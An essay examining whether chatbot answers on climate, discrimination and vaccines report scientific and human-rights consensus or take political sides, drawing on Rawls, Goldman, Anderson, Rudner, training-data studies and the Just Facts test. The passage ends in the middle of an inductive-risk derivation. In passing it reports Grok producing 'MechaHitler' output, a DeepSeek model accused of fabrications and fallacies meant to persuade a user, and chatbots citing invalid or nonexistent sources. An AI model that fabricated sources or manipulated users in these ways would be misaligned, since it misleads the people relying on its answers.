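# Whether AI answers on climate, discrimination and public health are political positions or reports of consensus

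## What an AI's answer can contain, and what "consensus" and "political" mean

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. The best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People ask them about climate change, discrimination and vaccines, and the answers mostly follow the findings of scientific bodies and the language of human-rights law. Some readers take these answers as reports of what researchers and states have agreed on, while others see them as political statements presented as neutral. Readers disagree partly about the evidence, but also because a single answer usually contains several kinds of statement and because people use "consensus" and "political" in more than one sense.

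### Three kinds of claim in one answer

Take the question "Is climate change a serious problem, and what should we do?" In November 2024 Nerlich (2024), in *Chatting with chatbots about the climate crisis*, put a similar one to five chatbots and got much the same account of the science from all of them, followed by a list of urgent actions. A short answer on that pattern would run roughly like this:

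> Human activity has warmed the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. If emissions continue at today's rate, heatwaves will become more frequent and more intense. This is a serious problem. It would be unfair to leave the costs to people not yet born. Governments should put a price on carbon dioxide and replace coal with cleaner sources of power.

The first two sentences are empirical claims, meaning statements about the past, present or future that evidence can support or refute. Temperature records and studies of causes bear on the first. The second is a conditional forecast, which evidence from the coming decades could refute.

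The sentence about people not yet born is a value judgement, a statement about what is good, fair or worthwhile. Evidence alone cannot settle it, because two people may accept every figure about future damage and still disagree about what the living owe their descendants.

The last sentence is a policy recommendation, a statement about what should be done, and it needs both empirical claims and value judgements to support it. Someone who recommends a carbon price believes that it would cut emissions (an empirical claim) and that the cut is worth the higher fuel bills (a value judgement). A reader can accept all the earlier sentences and still reject this one, perhaps because they prefer other measures or worry about poor households.

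The remaining example, "This is a serious problem", fits none of the three neatly, because "serious" both indicates the size of the effects and judges that they matter. Philosophers call such words "thick". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that applying them seems to involve evaluation and description together. The word "dangerous" raises the same difficulty in the UN climate treaty, which commits states to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that science can only partly support a definition of the word, and that defining it "inherently involves normative judgements" (IPCC, 2007).

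Actual chatbot answers are often more tangled than the invented one. In Nerlich's test, Claude referred to a "global scientific and political consensus" that rapid decarbonisation is "essential to avoid the worst-case scenarios". The phrase combines an agreement among researchers with an agreement among governments. Evidence can test whether rapid decarbonisation is essential to avoid those scenarios, but the claim becomes advice only for someone who wants to avoid them enough to accept rapid change. Nerlich's question was not neutral either, since she asked what the chatbots made of the climate "crisis". Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes an answer from Grok that called climate change "a serious threat" whose immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". How immediacy varies with geography and timeframe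 can be measured, but "perspective" could mean a difference in values or imply that the measurements themselves are a matter of opinion.

Numbers can also mix facts with values. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked AI models what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and, separately, what emitting it "should" cost. The models tended to give a higher figure for the damage than for the recommended price, possibly because "should" brings in other considerations, such as trade-offs with other social aims. But even the damage figure depends partly on values. For comparison, Kunkel and colleagues cite a German government estimate of 300 euros a tonne, which assumes a time preference rate of 1%, meaning that it gives harm less weight the further in the future it occurs. How much less weight to give future harm is partly an ethical choice.

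The word "discriminatory" is troublesome in questions about employers. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongful discrimination*, asked about a thousand English speakers how contradictory it sounds to call a company's policy discriminatory but "not morally wrong", on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 6.02, above the midpoint of 5. With "selective" or "preferential" in place of "discriminatory", averages stayed below 4.6. The effect was weaker when the sentence described behaviour rather than a policy (5.05, no different from the midpoint), and ratings varied widely, so many participants evidently heard no contradiction. Still, many readers will take "this hiring policy is discriminatory" as a condemnation as well as a finding, while "the company interviewed fewer women than equally qualified men" states only the finding.

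In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova argues that science should not avoid words that carry value judgements. She calls an empirical claim "mixed" when the definition of one of its terms presupposes a value judgement, as in the claim that living in East Saint Louis harms health. "Health" depends on some idea of what it is to be well, and much of public health therefore consists of mixed claims. Alexandrova would keep them on three conditions: researchers state the built-in values openly, check whether the claim holds despite disagreement about those values, and consult the people concerned. The second condition is a useful test for chatbot answers too. "Measles harms health" passes because hardly anyone holds a view of health on which measles is harmless. "Climate change is the most serious problem of our time" fails because people who agree about the damage rank it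 differently against war or poverty.

### How a chatbot's answer is formed

A chatbot's answers come from training on text that people wrote. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word across very large amounts of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the sources as public internet pages, material from partner organisations, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Training adjusts numbers inside the model, called "weights", that determine which words are likely to follow others. The model does not store copies of the text. Some randomness remains, so the same question can produce different answers.

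Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* describes a method used for an early version, in which people write example answers and compare alternatives, and training steers the model towards the answers they preferred. Anthropic also has crowd workers choose between answers. Automated rating now supplements human rating, and is one way a developer's written rules enter training. Anthropic has published a "constitution", a long statement of the values it wants Claude's behaviour to reflect, and uses Claude to write training examples and rank possible responses in line with it. Anthropic has also rewarded its models for answers that match chosen character traits, including not producing rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views.

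Developers can add further rules through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's question. On his weblog, Willison quotes a part of Claude Opus 5's system prompt that deals with export controls on Anthropic's own models. It instructs the model to give a fair and accurate account, leave out personal opinions, and look for newer information when it can search the web. A model's training text stops at a certain date, which for Opus 5 is May 2026, so answers about anything later depend heavily on which pages the search returns.

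Each of these stages could tilt an answer politically. The most direct evidence on the training text comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), who sampled the training data of three families of open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. Only about 5% of the pre-training text was political, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The imbalance was largest in the example answers used for post-training. Across eight policy issues, stances in the data correlated strongly with stances in the models' output (r = 0.88). The study covered only a few issues and model families, and a correlation does not prove that the data caused the stances, but a causal link is plausible because the correlation was already present in most models before post-training.

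*AI models and their "knowledge" of climate change* (2026), a post on the blog of the climatologist Judith Curry, argues that because models cannot judge the merit of science, the value of their answers depends on the data that developers feed in and the weight they give it. This is a largely fair description of the process, but it doesn't settle whether any particular answer is true. Training text can lean heavily to one side because the evidence does, as with the shape of the Earth. To check an answer about warming or vaccines, a reader has to go to the evidence behind it, which in practice usually means asking what the experts agree on.

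### Scientific consensus and human-rights consensus

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among researchers in the relevant field, reached through published and tested evidence. Reviews collect and weigh the studies on one question, and on large subjects an official body may assess the whole literature. In climate science that body is the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Its chair, Skea (2025), explains in *Aspiring to consensus* that IPCC authors attach terms such as "high confidence" to their findings according to the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement. They must also record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus.

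Governments also take part by approving the summary for policymakers, and they can record dissent. A footnote to the 2007 report notes that Austria could not agree with a sentence about how much electricity nuclear power could supply by 2030. The process can also produce errors. The same assessment included a poorly supported date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers, for which the IPCC expressed regret in 2010. As evidence accumulated, the panel's conclusions became firmer, from a "discernible human influence" on climate in 1995 to "unequivocal" human warming in its sixth assessment.

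Human-rights consensus is broad agreement among states and legal bodies on a norm, shown in declarations, treaties, laws and court rulings. States can vote on a norm, as they did in 1948 when the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Later treaties, such as the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, bind the states that ratify them. Parliaments put the norms into national law, as Britain's did in the Equality Act 2010, and courts decide what they require in particular cases. Norms are worded differently from assessment reports. A UN definition that Willemsen and colleagues quote describes discrimination as "any unfair treatment or arbitrary distinction" on grounds such as race, sex or religion. "Unfair" and "arbitrary" suit a norm, but a researcher who wanted to count cases would first have to replace them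 with something measurable.

New evidence can overturn a scientific consensus, but no experiment could refute the norm that employers must not reject applicants for their race. States could only abandon that norm, or people could argue that it is mistaken. A treaty, in turn, cannot show how many employers break the rule. When a chatbot's answer contains the words "there is a consensus that", a reader therefore needs to know who agrees, and whether they agree on a finding or on a norm.

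### Three senses of "political"

People call a statement political because parties dispute it, because somebody makes it to favour a side, or because it has consequences for policy. "Human activity has warmed the planet" is political in the first sense in the United States, where many Republican politicians reject or play down the claim and most Democrats accept it. It is also political in the third sense, since there would be little case for taxing carbon emissions if it were false. It is political in the second sense when a campaign leaflet uses it to favour a side, but not necessarily when a physics teacher writes it on the board, and it is equally true in both places.

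The purpose behind a chatbot's answer has to come from the people who train, instruct or question it. Sometimes that purpose is explicit, as in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), for which researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade people on 60 policy issues. Its messages in 1,500 conversations contained 12,681 checkable factual claims, about two per message. Advocacy can therefore consist largely of empirical claims, so a factual tone is weak evidence that nobody is taking sides. A dispute between parties over a claim also doesn't show that someone who states it is taking sides.

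English law has had to separate these senses because schools in England may not promote partisan political views. The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) relies on a 2007 court case about showing Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* to pupils. The court took "partisan" to mean one-sided and "political views" to mean views expressed with a political purpose, such as changing the law. But when teachers decide whether an *issue* is political, the guidance has them consider, among other things, whether the main parties disagree on it. Under the guidance, the facts of climate change are not a political issue, though the solutions may be. Opposition to racism is classed as a shared principle, and a call to withdraw funding from the police as a partisan view. If the test of party disagreement were applied strictly, climate science would become a political issue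 as soon as a main party denied it. The Department for Education avoids this by exempting topics on which there is a factual consensus.

Human-caused warming is a politicised fact, meaning a well-supported empirical claim that people accept or reject along party lines. Answers about such facts are prone to false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A chatbot would do this if it gave one paragraph to the evidence for human-caused warming and an equally respectful one to the claim that it is a hoax. The guidance for schools rules out any duty to present false balance, and *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), which tested models with sceptical questions on climate, vaccines and evolution, found that they did not resort to it. But supporters and opponents of a carbon tax disagree partly about what is fair and what is worth paying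 for, so an answer can give both sides equal space without misstating the evidence, as long as it corrects any false empirical claim that either side relies on.

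## The case that these answers report knowledge and shared norms

In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2025) observes that users of X who call on Grok in the middle of an argument often get an answer they were not looking for. Although xAI has tried to bring Grok closer to the company's ideological views, he found it surprisingly consistent in giving accurate answers on climate change, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified food, all subjects on which Americans divide along ideological lines. However, Scientific American has also quoted Grok output that played down the urgency of climate change.

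His explanation is that language models are "at their core consensus machines". Both stages of training favour common, consistent answers over rare or very new ones, so a user has to work to make a model cast doubt on something climate scientists broadly accept.

Hausfather says a model's "consensus" is the answer that its data and later training make most likely for a given prompt, and "isn't a vote of experts". The argument therefore also has to assume that the most likely answer matches what the experts think. It does in his four examples, but next-word prediction favours claims that are common in text, and some mistakes are very common. The wording of the prompt also matters, since a user who asks for evidence against a hypothesis will tend to get a different answer. Hausfather's account explains why chatbots usually repeat expert opinion, but whether they are right to do so depends on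 how trustworthy that opinion is.

### From expert agreement to a plain answer

The argument for trusting it, and for calling the result non-partisan, runs like this:

1. People who cannot assess the evidence themselves should accept what the relevant experts agree on.
2. Agreement is evidence of truth if the experts reached it independently.
3. A political party's denial does not change that evidence.
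4. A chatbot that states the agreed claim is therefore reporting it, and takes no side.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a case for deference. She argues that people mostly decide what to believe about science by deciding whom to believe, and that anyone with a high-school education and access to the Web can do this well. They can check whether a speaker publishes research in the field, has a financial interest in the answer, or responds to criticism. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still tell that the other person didn't answer the palaeontologist's evidence.

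Anderson advises people to suspend judgement until the experts agree, then to accept the consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent. She tried her method on global warming, using only what a simple Google search brings up. She found the IPCC's reports and Oreskes's 2004 survey of research papers, in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

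This argument defends deference to experts, but someone who simply accepts a chatbot's answer has skipped the checks. *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* reproduces a Google answer from December 2025 that reported "over 99% consensus among scientists". Its sources included the US Environmental Protection Agency and the NRDC, an environmental campaign group that adds little by Anderson's criteria. The percentage also depends on which papers are counted. Oreskes's figures amount to 75% of all the papers, or 100% of those that took a position. The answer was right about the warming, but a literature survey and an IPCC report would have given the reader better reason to believe it.

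Whether agreement is evidence depends on how people came to agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if he is reliable. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose that experts X and Y both accept a claim H. Their joint support for H is the product of two ratios:

> [P(X accepts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X accepts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is false)]

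If experts X and Y each accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, X's acceptance of a claim H multiplies the odds that H is true by 4. If Y judges independently and also accepts H, the odds rise 16-fold in total, which would take someone who began at 50% to about 94%. If Y copies X, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the same person stays at 80%.

An expert who agrees with another adds weight even without full independence, provided that they checked the other's reasons for faults and would have objected on finding one. Goldman thinks outsiders may often presume this of scientists, who have reason to criticise one another. He accepts that numbers may settle the matter when almost all experts agree, but not when the split is more even, because the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent. Barnett similarly argues that if one could have predicted with certainty that twenty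 thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only one opinion. *When experts disagree* (2006) disputes Goldman's principle and says that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. If the paper is right, large numbers count for more than Goldman allows, so it doesn't help someone who distrusts consensus.

Experts can also agree for bad reasons. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, recalls a 1956 report on atomic radiation in which leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared losing authority to physicists and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. Miller would infer knowledge from consensus only where the researchers share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence point the same way, and the group is socially diverse. The consensus on human-caused warming fits these conditions well, since physics, thermometers,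 ocean measurements and satellites all support it and researchers in many countries have worked on the subject.

Research funding is a further problem in medicine. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A vaccine sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence from studies that manufacturers did not fund, and a good answer about vaccines would point to it.

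By the same reasoning, some kinds of agreement add little or no evidence. Geden (2025) describes a core function of the IPCC as creating a "scientifically authoritative but politically legitimized consensus". Governments' approval makes the IPCC's summaries easier to use in negotiations, but the evidence is in the underlying studies. Nerlich's five chatbots gave similar accounts of climate science, but this also adds little evidence. Their developers drew on much of the same public text, so the chatbots are closer to the guru's followers than to five independent researchers.

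Goldman's formula also applies to a party's denial, which counts against a claim only if the party would be less likely to deny the claim if it were true. If party members take their view of warming from their leaders, and the leaders would hold it whatever the temperature records showed, the denial is not evidence about the climate. The same may be true of the other party's endorsement. Critics of a field sometimes have a better argument. Goldman warns that a bias can run through a whole discipline, for instance because it leaves out certain viewpoints, and that outsiders will struggle to detect this. Evidence that a field had ignored good work by conservatives would be a reason to trust its consensus less. This concern is stronger for research on discrimination than for the physics of greenhouse gases.

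The final step, from reporting to taking no side, is easiest to defend when the answer is worded as a report. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng proposes that courts stop asking jurors whether drug A causes disease X and instead ask whether the scientific community believes that it does. Likewise, a sceptic can check the sentence "climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet" and accept it while still thinking the scientists mistaken. "Humans are warming the planet" asserts the warming itself, so it needs the earlier steps to justify it. Either sentence can be written without aiming to favour a party, though both matter to policy. The argument doesn't extend to a sentence recommending a carbon price, because scientists, as Anderson says, have no special expertise on value judgements.

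### Equality as shared terms for argument

Advocates make a similar case for answers that take equality for granted. Nearly all states have accepted in law that people of every race have equal rights. And citizens can hardly argue about hiring rules unless they first agree that all applicants count equally. On this view, a chatbot that treats racial discrimination as wrong relies on a premise already shared in law and public debate.

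The American philosopher John Rawls developed the best-known theory of such shared terms. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) writes that "we" are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He calls these convictions "provisional fixed points" that any account of justice must fit, though they are open to revision in principle. He is much less sure about the correct distribution of wealth.

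A free society will always contain people with conflicting religions and philosophies, so its basic terms cannot rest on any one of them. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, suggests that people can support the same terms for different moral reasons. One of his imagined citizens accepts basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, another because they follow Kant or Mill, and a third because the political values alone seem sufficient. Rawls contrasts this with the truce between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who tolerated each other only while neither could win. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to its terms even if their own side became dominant.

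That contrast weakens the appeal to treaties, because a government may sign for advantage. The number of signatures doesn't show whether governments signed out of conviction or only as a truce. Rawls was also writing about citizens of constitutional democracies, not about agreement among all the world's governments. The wide acceptance of equality norms makes an overlapping consensus on them more plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

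Where there is such a consensus, Rawls says, it takes some questions "off the political agenda". His examples are slavery and serfdom, which no majority may vote to bring back and which the established parties treat as settled. Other questions stay open, including what fair distribution requires and where one liberty should give way to another. By this standard, a chatbot may treat it as settled that citizens of every race have equal basic rights, but it may not treat the question of whether employers should use quotas as settled. Rawls also does not infer that a conception of justice is true because people agree on it, and leaves that step to each citizen. A chatbot that followed him would describe equality as a shared norm without claiming that anyone had proved it.

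The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes Rawls's related idea of public reason as a requirement that the rules of common life be in some sense justifiable to everyone they are meant to bind. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls expresses this as a criterion of reciprocity, which requires people who propose terms to think it reasonable for others, as free and equal citizens, to accept those terms. He asks what reasons could meet that criterion and still justify slavery or denying women the vote. *Confronting race through Rawls's political philosophy* (2025) points out that Rawls is therefore not neutral towards doctrines of racial superiority.

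Rawls applied public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office, and expressly not to "media of any kind", so he doesn't require chatbots to talk this way. Advocates can apply the idea to chatbots only by analogy, arguing that a chatbot answers people of every faith and party and does well to use premises they can share. The analogy is reasonable, but it won't persuade everybody. Rawls held, for example, that a government which opposed same-sex marriage as such would be relying on a religious or comprehensive moral doctrine. Someone who holds such a doctrine may accept democracy and still feel that relying on public reason decides the question against them.

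Public reason also covers facts. Rawls (1987) limits it to common sense and to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". If that means controversial among citizens, a party could remove climate science from public reason by disputing it. The case for plain answers therefore depends on reading it as controversial among scientists.

### What is lost when a model hedges

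Hausfather hopes mainly that chatbots will give people a shared picture of reality. Search engines offer many pages, and someone who doubts vaccines can soon find one that agrees, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer meant to be the best available. He compares the possible effect to the decades when large audiences watched the same evening news, though he admits that the agreement of that period is easy to exaggerate. He fears that models will split as television did and that people will choose the one that confirms their views. Sanders and Hendricks made a similar argument in 2023 in Eos, an Earth-science magazine. They suggested that questioning a trustworthy chatbot about climate evidence might feel more objective than talking to a person one suspects of bias, and they too warned of political polarisation among AI systems.

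In 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok soon began calling itself "MechaHitler". Hausfather takes some comfort from this. He infers that crude attempts to tilt a model may make it less useful to business customers, and he expects the leading models to stay in the mainstream while weaker ones become more slanted. One failure is limited evidence for these conclusions, and he concedes that developers may learn to shift a model on one topic without affecting others.

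Hedging does harm even if models never split. Under Anderson's rule, readers should suspend judgement when experts disagree, so a reader told that experts disagree about evolution will suspend judgement when they shouldn't. Anderson counts irresponsible mass media among the reasons why American opinion on warming lags behind the science. Hedging on equality norms does a different kind of harm, because an answer that weighs up whether some races deserve fewer rights treats the standing of some of its readers as an open question. A chatbot can treat such questions as settled without being evasive. Rawls thought that an account of justice should explain why it takes a question off the agenda, and a chatbot can do the same while accurately describing opposing views.

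### The objection that experts have been wrong before

Vickers's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* lists some well-known scientific failures. Astronomers once believed that the Sun went round the Earth, nineteenth-century scientists inferred mental strengths from skull shape, and many in the twentieth century fiercely opposed the idea that continents drift. If experts were wrong then, a chatbot that repeats today's consensus may be spreading claims that will turn out to be false.

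Vickers, a philosopher of science, thinks some scientific claims are safe from being overturned. His threshold in *What is future-proof science?* (2022) is that at least 95% of the relevant scientific community must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact, and that community must be large, international and diverse. He says no claim that met this threshold has ever been overturned. In *Inverse*, he adds that the scientists must be willing to state the claim "unambiguously and without caveats or hedging".

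This is a strong reply, but the record behind it is shorter than "the entire history of science" suggests. Large, international and diverse research communities are fairly recent, and nobody polled the scientists of earlier centuries, so historians have to estimate whether an old claim would have passed. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* also cautions that although a hypothesis that yields correct predictions must be at least partly true, scientists may not know which part will last. Miller's example is Newton's mechanics, which is strictly false but still accurate enough for bridges and satellites.

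An AI answer should express the most confidence in the core of a well-tested claim and less in its details. It can state without qualification that humans have warmed the planet and that species evolved, but should give a range for how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause. An answer about vaccine safety should name the vaccine and the risk, because "vaccines are safe" is too vague to state without qualification. If a serious minority of specialists disagrees with the rest, the answer should mention the minority. On new questions it should give the date of the evidence, since official advice can change, as it did several times during the Covid-19 pandemic. Degrees of confidence don't suit a norm such as racial equality, so the answer should report that nearly all states have accepted it in law and then give the reasons people offer for it.

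## The case that "consensus" answers take political sides

Critics on both the right and the left deny that repeating the conclusions of recognised bodies makes a chatbot neutral. Critics on the right say the bodies themselves lean left. Those on the left mostly accept the science in the answers but object that the remedies leave existing institutions alone. Philosophers of science add that even if the bodies had no political lean, somebody would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to state a claim as fact.

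### Institutions that the right does not accept as neutral

In a 2024 article on Judith Curry's blog, Leigh Haugen objects that search engines and AI models default to NASA, the IPCC and the United Nations for questions about climate change, and regards these bodies as promoters of one account. Haugen argues that governments pay for most climate research and want the powers and revenue that climate policy brings. According to Haugen, scientists who doubt the accepted view lose grants and posts and so publish less, and a model trained on the remaining research repeats the accepted view as "incontrovertible truth".

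If all this were correct, the number of bodies that agree would mean little, just as a thousand followers add no evidence for the views of Goldman's guru. Some of it is correct. Governments do approve the IPCC's summaries, and American academics do lean left. In *Homogenous*, Langbert (2018) examined the party registration of 8,688 professors at leading liberal arts colleges and found about ten Democrats for every Republican. The ratio was below two to one in engineering and about 44 to one in sociology, a field that studies discrimination.

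Haugen goes much further, describing climate policy as a scheme by wealthy families to control the world, and is careless with evidence. Haugen attributes a passage about finding "a new enemy to unite us" to the Club of Rome's 1972 report, but it comes from a 1991 book. An incentive to reach a conclusion also doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Around 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who distrusted the existing temperature records, set up the Berkeley Earth project. One of its donors was a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. Muller's team recalculated land temperatures and found nearly the same warming as NASA had, and in 2012 he wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause.

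Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that the sources cited by search-enabled models skewed to the left, yet the rating company NewsGuard scored nearly 99% of those sources as generally credible. A sceptic may distrust NewsGuard too, and any other list of trusted outlets would raise the same dispute over who compiled it. Checking particular claims against data that both sides accept avoids that dispute.

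Some critics extend the charge to discrimination. In *Lies Our Machines Tell Us*, Lisikh (2025) describes debating systemic racism with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and accuses the model of using logical fallacies and fabrications to persuade him. One debate can't show how often models do this. But the term "systemic racism" covers both measurable gaps between groups and a theory of what causes them, so a model that treated both as established would be claiming more than the gaps can prove.

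### The Just Facts test

The right's case would be stronger if chatbots gave false answers as well as relying on left-leaning sources. In 2026 the research institute Just Facts tested for such answers, and its president, James Agresti, reports the results in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). His team put 100 multiple-choice questions to the paid versions of four chatbots, whose developers have since released newer models. Each question targeted a falsehood that the team attributed to the left or the right. One asked whether government funding per college student had risen or fallen since 2000, after inflation. Just Facts calculates a rise of 31%, whereas Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had claimed a fall by leaving out federal money. The team chose its method of analysis before starting and used new accounts so that the chatbots had no user history to adapt to.

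| Chatbot | Correct on falsehoods from the right | Correct on falsehoods from the left | Cited sources that existed and were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (5.5) | 94% | 75% | 57% |
| Gemini (3.1 Pro) | 91% | 76% | 49% |
| Claude (Opus 4.7) | 91% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok (4.3) | 73% | 84% | 32% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the reported total of 74 wrong answers are consistent only with a split of 67 questions on falsehoods from the left and 33 on falsehoods from the right. ChatGPT therefore got 17 of the 67 wrong and 2 of the 33, and one or two more errors in the smaller group would have made its gap statistically insignificant. A separate test points in the same direction, though. Forum AI asked the same four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*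 (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the left, while Grok's mainly tilted to the right.

Official figures support the Just Facts verdicts but also show how much the wording matters. One question was what share of American households with children have at least one child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. All four chatbots correctly chose "less than 1%". Researchers at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) found that in 0.9% of such households, children went hungry, skipped a meal or went a whole day without food at some time in 2024, and the share on any one day can hardly be higher. USDA's *18.4 percent of households with children were affected by food insecurity* gives a figure twenty times as large, but for a broader problem that includes parents who go short of food to shield their children. A politician who calls the larger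 figure "hunger" rather than "food insecurity" is exaggerating. But by opening an answer on child poverty with one figure or the other, a chatbot could favour one side without saying anything false.

Another question was whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Donald Trump has claimed. Just Facts marks "No" as correct and ranks the country fifth of 36. Luxembourg spends more, so "No" is right, but Trump's claim is not far off. *Education Expenditures by Country* (2023), from the US government's education statistics agency, NCES, puts American spending in 2019 at $15,500 per pupil, 38% above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Someone who repeats Trump's claim is wrong about the ranking but may still be right that American schools are generously funded.

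The question about Covid-19 vaccines is harder to mark. Just Facts asked whether total deaths in the main Pfizer and Moderna trials were higher with the vaccine or the placebo, and gives "about the same" as the answer. This matches Pfizer's published results, which report 15 deaths in the vaccine group and 14 in the placebo group during the blinded part of its trial, out of about 22,000 people in each. Claude answered "Vaccine" and added that "real-world evidence" had later reversed the finding. Agresti counts this caveat as a falsehood from the left. The caveat was badly worded, since there was no significant finding to reverse. But there were too few deaths to show whether a vaccine slightly raises or lowers the overall death rate, so a reader deciding whether to get vaccinated would also need studies of larger populations, even though those are more open to bias. Agresti gives the trials'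 death rates more weight than such studies, and a specialist could disagree with him without being on the left.

The main weakness of the test is that Just Facts chose the falsehoods. Nobody has a full list of each side's false claims to sample fairly, and harder questions on one side could alone produce a gap. Agresti acknowledges that many of the questions were already online, and that their exact wording may have made them easier than ordinary ones. The results are moderate evidence that ChatGPT repeated errors common on the left more often than errors common on the right, and weak evidence about the other three chatbots. They give little support to Haugen's argument, because several of the answers that Just Facts marks as correct rest on government statistics, so in those cases a chatbot lost points for departing from an official source.

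### Accurate science and cautious remedies

Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, objects from the left to what chatbots recommend. For a study in Environmental Research Letters, he and his colleagues wrote 14 prompts about the definition, evidence, causes, consequences and solutions of environmental problems. Three researchers each gave the prompts to four chatbots for each of nine problems, including climate change, soil erosion and marine plastic. The team coded the 1,512 answers for types of bias and searched them for particular words.

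Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) reports that the chatbots tended to propose incremental remedies. They often recommended public awareness and education, which surprised van der Ven, who says overwhelming evidence suggests these measures do not work. They named governments as most responsible and largely overlooked investors. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven adds that nearly all the answers omitted the term "environmental justice", and that the chatbots avoided proposals to rethink endless economic growth or dismantle colonialism. They often mentioned the vulnerability of Indigenous peoples but seldom that of women or Black people.

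The study tested models that are now old: ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Claude Instant and Claude 2 from Anthropic. Among these, the newer versions were as biased as the older ones. Earth Hero's *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?*, an informal test by a campaign group, later reported similar lists of remedies from newer chatbots. But the chatbots in Nerlich's 2024 test listed urgent actions. The caution may have faded, or it may depend on whether the question contains the word "crisis".

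Part of van der Ven's complaint rests on values. Whether a remedy is too modest depends on the goal and on what people would give up for it, and someone who believes that growth helps the poor would not fault an answer for not proposing to end growth. The finding about blame is also ambiguous, because "Who is most responsible?" can mean who caused a problem or who has the authority to fix it, and "governments" is a sensible answer to the second question.

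An AI answer can match the consensus in every sentence and still omit the part that one side considers most important. *In the end, the story of climate change was one of hope*, an analysis of stories that ChatGPT wrote about global warming, found them generally in line with the IPCC on causes, impacts and ways of cutting emissions, with no evident misinformation. Yet the stories neglected climate justice, although the IPCC's reports stress that some social groups suffer more than others. That omission is hard to defend, because unequal harm is an empirical claim in the same reports that the stories otherwise followed.

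Georgetown Law's *Generative AI’s Other Environmental Problem* attributes the caution to training, which favours the views that appear most often online and so "cements the status quo". Haugen blames the same process for excluding climate sceptics. Both complaints can be true, because a model can repeat an error common among Democrats and also leave out measures that socialists want. Criticism from both directions therefore doesn't prove that a model is neutral, and a moderate list of remedies is also a political position.

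### How much evidence is enough

More varied training text might address some of these complaints, but it would not remove the need to decide when evidence is sufficient. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make this decision whenever they accept a hypothesis, because evidence never makes one certain. He argued that the decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

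Suppose that the evidence gives a 30% probability that a new vaccine causes a rare heart condition, and that a health agency must either announce a link or say that there is none. Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm, which would put people off a useful vaccine, and *M* the harm of missing a real link. With probability *p* that the link is real, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from announcing it and *p* × *M* from denying it. Announcing does less harm when

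> *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

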